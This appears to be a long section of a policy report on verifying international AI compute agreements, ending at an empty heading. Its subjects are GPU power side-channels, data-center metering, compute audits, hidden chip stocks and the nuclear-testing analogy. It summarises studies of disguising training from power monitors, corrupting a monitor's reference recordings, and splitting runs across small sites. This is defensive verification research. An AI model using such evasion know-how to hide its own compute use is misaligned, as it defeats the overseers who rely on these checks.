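Inspectors can use their own sensor to measure the current a chip draws, without relying on the operator's software. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. The update uses less power than the rest of the step, so it causes a recognizable dip in the current.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

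They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, which spreads small updates among long stretches of inference, 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

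### Kimpson's experiment

Software that learns from examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise that wasn't among them. In November, Kimpson tried a monitor that learned only what declared work looks like and flagged everything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). To evade it, an operator has to make a training run resemble the specific work declared, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

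Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, ran a small model for inference, trained a model or did other work. The monitor learned from recordings of idle time and inference. It judged five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when three of five successive judgments were suspicious. The main results were:

- The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.
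- It found all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated training with declared inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.
- It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false alarm rate is less certain than 8.8 hours of monitoring would suggest, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm during that half hour of inference, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

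The monitor also depends on the reference recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left all idle time out of these recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would notice such a failure immediately.

Other errors gave no outward sign. Kimpson used some recordings to teach the monitor what normal work looks like and others to set the threshold for an alarm. When idle time appeared only in the threshold recordings, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, yet it raised no alarms on declared work. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by training a model while inspectors made the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work completely hid one kind of disguised training.

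Inspectors can test the monitor by running training they know about. They would have to include disguised training, because the corrupted monitor missed it while still flagging more than 99% of ordinary training. They would also have to control the reference recordings and make them on several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

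An alarm shows only that the work does not match the declaration. The monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. Such an alarm is useful if an agreement requires operators to declare all their work. But a commercial site may run many models under changing demand, and inspectors would need recordings of each type of work. Kimpson tested one model with 168 million parameters, and the largest models have thousands of times as many.

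### From one chip to a whole data center

Installing a fast probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a huge job. A meter on the building's main power line would be simpler, but it would combine the power use of all the chips into one signal and take perhaps ten readings a second, too few to show the details that probes on single chips record.

However, the power swings of a large training run usually follow a cycle of about a second, which a slow meter can detect. When N chips work in step, their combined signal grows in proportion to N, while independent random variation among them grows only with the square root of N. With 29,000 chips, the ratio of signal to random variation is therefore about 170 times higher than with one chip.

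*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle in simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A meter that took two readings a second was enough.

They tested eight ways of hiding the cycle, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this form of hiding took 93% more compute to reach the same result. The running example would then need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000.

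These results may overstate how well the method would work in a real inspection. In the simulation, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI computing power. At a 1,000 MW site, the running example would account for only 4%, so inspectors would probably have to meter each part of the site separately. Batteries could also smooth out the cycle before it reached the meter, so Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips. Some legitimate work also has a similar cycle.

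Power measurements are much less informative about the amount of hidden work. The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers being processed, their precision and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in the worst case for Nvidia's A100 chips, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster.

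If inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. At the 100,000-chip site, that would be 5,900 chips, which is too few for the 100-day run but not far below the 7,900 H100s needed to finish it in a year.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is Mauricio Baker of the US research organization RAND, combines many of these methods into six layers. It draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

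| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | A supplier could build in a hidden flaw, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data exchanged between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Check that recomputed work accounts for all the compute, using measurements such as power | It probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
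| Whistleblower programs | Help employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Participants may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other states can hardly check the evidence |

Each complete layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance on its own, so several layers would provide backup. If each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, three layers together would have an 88% chance and all six a 98% chance. But a violator that avoids one layer may also avoid others. Network taps and analog sensors would both miss a training run at an undeclared site, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews.

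The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation. Evading the technical layers will probably remain possible until researchers have built and attacked real versions of them.

### Auditing how companies use compute

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed audits called verified compute allocation disclosures, which companies could begin before any treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any plan to slow AI needs these audits, because a company could evade most limits by doing forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

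Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs all its computing jobs, with details such as the user, chips, model and data.
2. It converts the chip time to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, including customer service, safety research and work that makes AI more capable. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
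4. An outside auditor checks them.

In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable. Under a limit, that share falls to 20%, while 51% goes to customers.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even then, though this is a projection for a proposed system rather than a measured error rate. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a reported share of 20% could actually be 26%. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the error would be 60,000 chips, enough to finish the running example in 48 days. Disclosures this accurate could reveal a large shift in a company's priorities, but they would be poor evidence that it had not carried out a particular run.

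Classifying the jobs may be as difficult as counting them. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but acknowledge having no precise definition. Customer service can fall into two categories because developers sometimes train new models on customers' conversations.

Lifland also argues that limiting only training runs is not enough. Developers would keep finding better methods and could make sudden progress once training resumed. The audits would therefore also have to cover research, including the many small experiments far below 10^26 FLOP.

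*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, December 6, 2026) reported that leading developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Monitoring model safety is a different job from checking how the companies divide their compute.

### Should inspectors check only inference?

An agreement would be easier to verify if it allowed declared data centers to run only finished, approved models. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the original questions on the approved model and compare the answers. Checking training requires much more data, because each step starts from the model state left by the previous step. For a model with a trillion parameters, that state can take up more than ten terabytes.

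One reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, recommends starting with inference checks. Until training checks are ready, inspectors would examine new models after developers finish them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that frequent memory wipes, or recomputation that leaves almost no room for hidden messages, would probably make training infeasible with current methods. It estimates that finding ways around such measures would take at least a year, unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

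That exception is a serious weakness, because an inference-only rule would let AI models keep doing research. Developers also use inference to produce training data, by having models attempt many problems and then training them on the successful attempts. Much of the computing for this is inference, which a declared site could do while another site updated the model. Dean and Larsen therefore count such work as AI development.

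Cankaya objects even to measuring the split between training and inference, because an approved model can be used for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would need evidence about each piece of work. Such evidence would cover more kinds of violation but require more records, and more sensitive ones.

Limiting every site to inference would be stricter than the 10^26 FLOP rule requires, because the rule allows declared training. A practical compromise would be to concentrate declared training at a few sites and check that the others run only inference. Most data centers would then need only the simpler inspections, although the problem of inference that feeds training would remain.

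### Pilots and readiness

Amodo Design runs a pilot facility that lets outside researchers measure the physical signals from AI chips. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used an H200 there, so their results do not show how well the methods work on other hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, analog sensors and other methods.

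| Method | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Committed logs | Hash functions are in everyday use, but states have not agreed what the logs should contain |
| Attestation of inference | Hardware is on sale, and *Beyond Training* thinks AI services could adopt it within two to three years |
| Network taps | Cankaya and colleagues have a design and expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
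| Recomputation | Software can reproduce results exactly, but rival states have not tested a joint system |
| Limits on links | Researchers have estimated the slowdown but not measured it for the largest models |
| Memory wipes | Amodo has tested them on one rack |
| Power sensing | Researchers have measured single chips and simulated a data center |
| Compute disclosures | Dean and Larsen have published a procedure |

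Estimates of how long the remaining work would take are short but untested. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that its measures would take about a year to put in place. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. States that wanted to pause training now would probably have to shut data centers down and confirm the shutdown with inspectors and satellites. Better workload checks would let the data centers reopen for permitted work.

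## AI work that could escape detection

Checks at declared data centers cannot reveal training runs elsewhere. A state that wanted to break an AI agreement could leave some of its chips undeclared and use them in secret. It could also make progress with few chips, for example by finding more efficient training methods or copying a finished model. Better monitoring would help find hidden chips, but it would help much less in detecting progress made with few chips.

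### How much compute a state could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is one of the few attempts to quantify hidden compute. Published in July 2026, it describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to build AI smarter than humans. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies the scenario recommends. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

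In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by 2029. The median estimate for the hidden stock was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's AI compute | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run | Largest run possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
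| 200,000 | 0.1% | 14 days | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 days | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1 day | 10^28 FLOP |

Any of these projects would evade a rule requiring states to declare runs above 10^26 FLOP. A covert project would probably still advance slowly, because compute seems to be a key driver of progress and the declared developers would have far more of it. About half of their 200 million chips would be used for AI research and development. Research that takes those 100 million chips a day would take 500,000 hidden chips more than six months.

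That comparison probably overstates the declared side's advantage. Its chips would belong to dozens of companies that repeat some of each other's work, and the agreement would restrict what they could do, while the covert project could use all its chips for forbidden work. The plan would also make AI research public, so the covert project would learn of every declared discovery. To address this, the plan would have declared developers advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy, and much less by improving their algorithms.

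The importance of a hidden stock also depends on how many chips everyone else has, so an agreement with stricter limits on chips needs better detection. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would hardly matter beside 200 million declared ones. If states had agreed to dismantle their AI chips, the same 100,000 might be the largest stock in the world.

The estimate is informed guesswork, and members of the team disagreed about it. There is little evidence to test it against, since even the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. After acquiring the chips, the project would also have to hide its electricity use, probably by dividing the chips among many buildings. The median project would draw about 1,300 MW if it used B200s, comparable to the largest data centers of 2026, although the chips of 2029 will presumably need less power for the same work.

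### Spreading a run over many small sites

Methods that reduce communication between chips also make it easier to spread a training run over several sites. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in the researchers' tests, which makes it practical to place the groups in different cities. The tested models were far smaller than Covenant-72B, let alone today's leading models.

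If the method worked at full scale, the 29,000 H100s in the running example could be split among 29 buildings with 1,000 chips each. Each building would draw about 1.4 MW, no more than many factories. A requirement to declare every site above 10 MW would cover none of them, and lowering the limit to 1 MW would also cover a vast number of businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

However, every additional site is another chance to be caught. If the chance of finding each site is s, and the sites are independent, the chance of finding at least one of the 29 is:

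1 − (1 − s)^29

Suppose an intelligence service has a 60% chance of finding a single 40 MW site, and the violator splits the run across 29 sites of 1.4 MW each. If the service has a 5% chance of finding each small site, its chance of finding at least one rises to 77%. If it has a 2% chance for each, that falls to 44%. The break-even point is about 3%, so splitting helps the violator only if a small site is about 20 times harder to find than the large one. That is plausible for satellites, since there is little for them to detect at a 1.4 MW site, but less plausible for human sources, because 29 sites need more staff, more suppliers and more officials who know about them.

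Negotiators should apply a compute threshold to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. A threshold that applied to each cluster separately would miss a training run distributed across several clusters.

### Informants and challenge inspections

A covert project would need researchers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk. Suppose 500 people know about it, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 39%, or 92% if each person's chance is 0.5%. Nobody can measure these individual chances in advance, and a government would try to lower them by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. The calculation mainly shows how much the size of the group matters, since a group of 50 would have only a 5% chance of a leak at the lower rate.

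Informants can also be wrong. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used it to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other governments would want evidence they could check before acting on an informant's claim.

An AI agreement could allow challenge inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can cover any site, declared or not. The host must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government and then finding nothing would be embarrassing.

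A delay of 108 hours would matter more for AI, because a host could erase records in that time and send the finished model elsewhere. A cooling system or a substation would be harder to remove, but would show only that the building could have held a data center. Inspectors would therefore need faster access, which a host would be even more reluctant to grant.

### How undeclared nuclear sites came to light

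States have searched for each other's secret nuclear sites for decades, and the results suggest how a search for secret data centers might go.

| Site or program | Work began | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
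| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence, which had photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of these cases. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center while secret work went on in other buildings there. Satellites were more useful once somebody knew where to look. Exposure took several years in most cases and more than a year in even the fastest, whereas the 10^26 FLOP run takes 100 days.

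Inspections of declared sites can still provide the first clue to undeclared work. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples of North Korea's plutonium and found that they did not match the country's account of how it had produced the material. American satellite images then pointed to two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them and in 1993 announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A gap in a chip inventory could similarly prompt a request to inspect undeclared sites, and a refusal would itself be informative.

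There have been false alarms as well. In the late 1990s, US officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility in a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but an American team that visited in 1999 found empty tunnels.

The table cannot provide a success rate because it leaves out any site that nobody has found. Its dates may also make intelligence agencies look slower than they were, since Western governments knew about Fordow for some time before they announced it.

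### Combining several chances of detection

Suppose chip accounting has a 50% chance of exposing a covert project, human sources 40% and satellites 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one exposes the project is 79%.

But the methods are unlikely to be independent, because a government that is careful about one kind of evidence is probably careful about the others. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful:

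| | Chip accounting | Human sources | Satellites | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless project | 80% | 65% | 50% | 96.5% |
| Careful project | 20% | 15% | 10% | 39% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 68% |

Each method performs as well on average as before, but the combined chance of detection falls from 79% to 68%. The 68% is itself an average, and a state willing to risk breaking a major treaty would presumably be careful, so the relevant figure is closer to 39%. If such a state would gain as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught, a 79% chance of detection would deter it, but a 39% chance would not.

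Dependence between detection methods can also help the inspecting side. A tip from an informant tells satellite analysts where to look, and their pictures can justify an inspection. If chips go missing, agencies have a reason to recruit informants near the site where the chips were last seen. Agencies that share information can do better than they would by simple multiplication of the probabilities, as long as at least one method produces a first lead.

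False alarms add up across methods, just as correct detections do. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and one flag is enough to raise an alarm, about 14% of innocent sites will raise one. Requiring two methods to agree would reduce that share to less than 1%, but in the independent example it would also reduce the chance of detection from 79% to 35%.

### The falling cost of a given capability

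Chip counts and searches for buildings are useful only while dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, for instance by cleaning up the training data or by activating only the relevant parts of a large model for each word. This makes their older chips more useful without any visible change.

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold every year. After two years, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day training run would then need only 3,200 H100s and 4.5 MW, and the state would not have to declare it.

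The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that compute needs had been halving about every eight months. Recent estimates range much more widely. The analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. This probably understates the total gain, because developers also improve how they divide compute between data and model size. At the high end, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold gains a year.

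| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 | 11,300 | 16 MW |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The run would still need a substantial data center at the slowest rate, but at the fastest it would fit into a large room. Methods based on finding buildings or counting millions of chips would not reliably detect it there.

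The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Davidson uses invented numbers to explain how companies are likely to calculate such gains. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about threefold. But some methods help only in large runs, so if the company had used its new methods with the 2025 amount of compute, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold.

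The same effect can be much larger over a wider range of training compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method makes training four times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP. A covert project with few chips would therefore benefit less from new methods than a leading company would, and gains measured in the largest runs may not apply to runs a hundred times smaller.

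Developers have already produced leading models below the threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The trend in training compute was a poor guide to this company, because extending it from 2024 would have put flagship models above the threshold by now.

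In an online discussion of the news, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more, and guessed that the company's strongest line began with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since would reduce the requirement to 10^26. Developers keep such figures secret, so outsiders cannot check that guess. If it is roughly right, the threshold still covers the most capable new models but will soon stop covering copies of today's best.

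### Evidence from pretraining loss

A recent change in another measure suggests progress may have accelerated. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

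Algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast, since loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. If, for illustration, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.1, a fall of 0.156 is equivalent to a 36-fold increase. OpenAI might have achieved this by using three times as much compute with methods 12 times as efficient, or 12 times as much compute with methods three times as efficient. The difference matters for detection because a larger run is easier to notice and a more efficient one is harder. Without OpenAI's compute figures, the loss curve cannot show which happened.

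The faster rate may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of test text is small. Mowshowitz considers an artifact possible but unlikely.

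The safest conclusion is that negotiators should not fix a rate of progress in advance. The curve is good evidence that the pace can change abruptly within a year, but it doesn't reliably show how much less compute a covert project would need.

### Progress outside the main training run

Some improvements barely affect a training run's total compute. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. The progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

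Longer reasoning adds to the compute used for inference. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. Writing that much for each of 10,000 difficult problems would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of the threshold. Separate machines with no fast links between them could also share the work. But teaching a model to reason can take a lot of compute, so a treaty should count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

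In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 reasoning model, to improve several smaller models. The largest Qwen model among them had 32 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this model on all of them once took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Distillation depended on the earlier training of both the stronger model and the one that learned from it, which took far more compute.

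China has a particular incentive to pursue such savings. Kyle Chan told the US House committee on competition with China in written testimony that Chinese companies focus more on efficient models partly because they have limited access to large-scale compute and capital. Export controls that make China's chips easier to count may therefore also encourage efficiency research, which would make the count less meaningful.

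A state could get a finished model without training one, by stealing the file from a rival or by downloading it if the developer has released it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single commercial storage drive and can run on about 16 H100s. Even when chip accounting could not prevent a state from secretly holding a copy, it would limit how much the state could do with it. A stock of 3,200 hidden H100s could run about 200 copies, each handling many tasks at a time, while a large declared data center could run thousands.

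### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported a California AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the higher figure would miss some capable models. The lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

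A lower compute threshold might describe the danger better, but violations would be much less likely to be detected. On H100s, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 chips and 4 MW, and a year-long run takes about 790 chips and 1.1 MW. In a country with 20 million chips, chip accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.015% to rule out the 100-day run.

More developers would also have to comply. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure. That may be right for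 some companies, but it is wrong for most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, which partly answers his objection in domestic law. Under a treaty, a state could exploit such an exemption by running its secret project through a small company.

The threshold would also have to keep falling. Compute needs would fall tenfold in about two years if they fell threefold a year, or in about five years at the slower rate of 1.6-fold a year. A treaty could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule to avoid a new negotiation each time. But the rule would burden harmless work if progress were slower than the schedule assumed, and it would still miss dangerous models if progress were faster.

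### Limiting models or research

Another option is to limit how capable models can be, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Developers could not get around this limit by using more efficient algorithms, because it applies to the loss a model reaches.

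Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of the recent progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately obvious example. A highly capable model that never produces the letter "Z" would have an infinitely bad score, because it would assign zero probability to some words in the test. They think competent auditors could probably catch such crude tricks but might struggle to say what counts as manipulation in less obvious cases. They still support the proposal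 as part of a wider system.

In an agreement between states, a limit on models' loss would not help reveal a covert project, because inspectors have to run a model to measure its loss and so can test only the models that a state shows them. Such a limit could still make an agreement about declared developers more precise.

A limit on finished models would also let unused algorithms build up, the same objection Lifland raises to limits on training runs alone. Larsen and colleagues add that others could steal these unused algorithms. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

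Restricting research would keep every compute threshold effective for longer, but it is the hardest of these measures to verify. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP takes about 29 H100s for ten days, so inspectors could hardly detect it from outside. They could examine computing logs and interview staff at declared companies, but would depend almost entirely on informants for undeclared ones. The rule would also have to distinguish forbidden research from work on safety or on making services cheaper for customers, which often uses the same methods.

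Limits on compute would help somewhat against covert research. If many improvements work only in large runs, as Davidson suggests, a secret team with a few hundred chips could not fully test them and would have to risk using methods it had never tried at scale. That would slow the team down, unless it had stolen methods that a large developer had already tested.

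## Where AI differs from nuclear testing

Nobody can test a nuclear weapon at full power without an explosion, and the explosion produces the waves that seismometers record. Training an AI model uses electricity and produces heat, but so do many other activities. However, training usually takes weeks and needs chips that only a few companies can make, so not every difference makes AI harder to verify.

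| Feature | Nuclear testing | AI training | Effect on verifying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | The explosion | Buildings, cooling and electricity, which ordinary industry also uses | Harder |
| Duration | Less than a second | Usually weeks or months | Easier |
| Link between measurement and danger | Follows from physics | Changes as algorithms improve | Harder |
| Who does the work | State laboratories | Mostly private companies | Harder at declared sites |
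| Violations needed for a large gain | Usually several | Perhaps one | Harder |
| Timing of detection | Often before the weapon is ready | Possibly after the developer has copied the model | Harder |
| Evidence left behind | Radioactive material underground | Files that the operator can erase | Harder |
| Supply of equipment | Little help in detecting tests | A few companies make the most advanced chips | Easier |

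Several of these differences are standard objections to the comparison, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the differences are more serious than others, and some affect only declared sites or only hidden ones.

### A signal that ordinary industry also produces

Seismologists also had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but they could do it from abroad because the two move rock differently. A state hiding a test can weaken the seismic waves but cannot easily make them look like an earthquake's. By contrast, a data center that trains models looks the same from outside as one that only runs them.

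Baker (2023) also notes, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that centrifuges enriching uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, while AI has no obvious equivalent.

This is the most serious difference for finding undeclared sites, and better sensors would solve only part of it. The wording of the agreement can also help. Under a complete test ban, every nuclear explosion is a violation, so identifying one is enough to prove a breach. A duty to declare large clusters would bring AI closer to this, because any undeclared one would be a violation, but analysts would still have to tell a cluster from a bitcoin mine.

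### An instant and a hundred days

An instrument has to be recording at the moment of a nuclear test to detect it, whereas the 100-day run in this report's example gives observers many chances at detection. Suppose a satellite gets one clear picture of the site every five days, and each picture has a 5% chance of making analysts suspicious. If these chances were independent, the 20 pictures taken during the run would have a 64% chance of raising suspicion. The true figure would be lower, since a disguise that works in one picture will probably work in the next.

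A long run also gives other states time to act. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion halfway, but a state confronted on day 40 of a 100-day run still has 60 days of computing left. A violator with more chips can shorten the run, to four days if it has a whole 1,000 MW site.

The advantage in detecting a training run lasts only while the run is under way. An underground test leaves radioactive material that decays at a known rate and that the testing state can hardly remove. A finished training run leaves chips that could have been used for something lawful and records that the operator can erase in minutes. Inspectors who held hashes of those records would notice the erasure at a declared site, but they would have nothing to compare at an undeclared one.

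### A moving link between compute and capability

The relation between a test's yield and its seismic magnitude has not changed since 1963. Seismologists made mistakes in estimating it, but each correction lasted, so decades of work let them detect smaller and smaller tests. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so monitors would have to detect smaller and smaller amounts of compute just to keep detecting the same capability.

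*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. It proposes using verification for the more modest aim of monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or the most compute-intensive research, but this would require major sacrifices. The modest aim is realistic, but it also makes an agreement less valuable to the states that sign it, so they may tolerate less intrusion.

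A nuclear test is also only a proxy for what governments fear, so the contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion. A test ban could not have prevented that weapon, but it would have made later, more advanced designs much harder to develop with confidence.

### State laboratories and private companies

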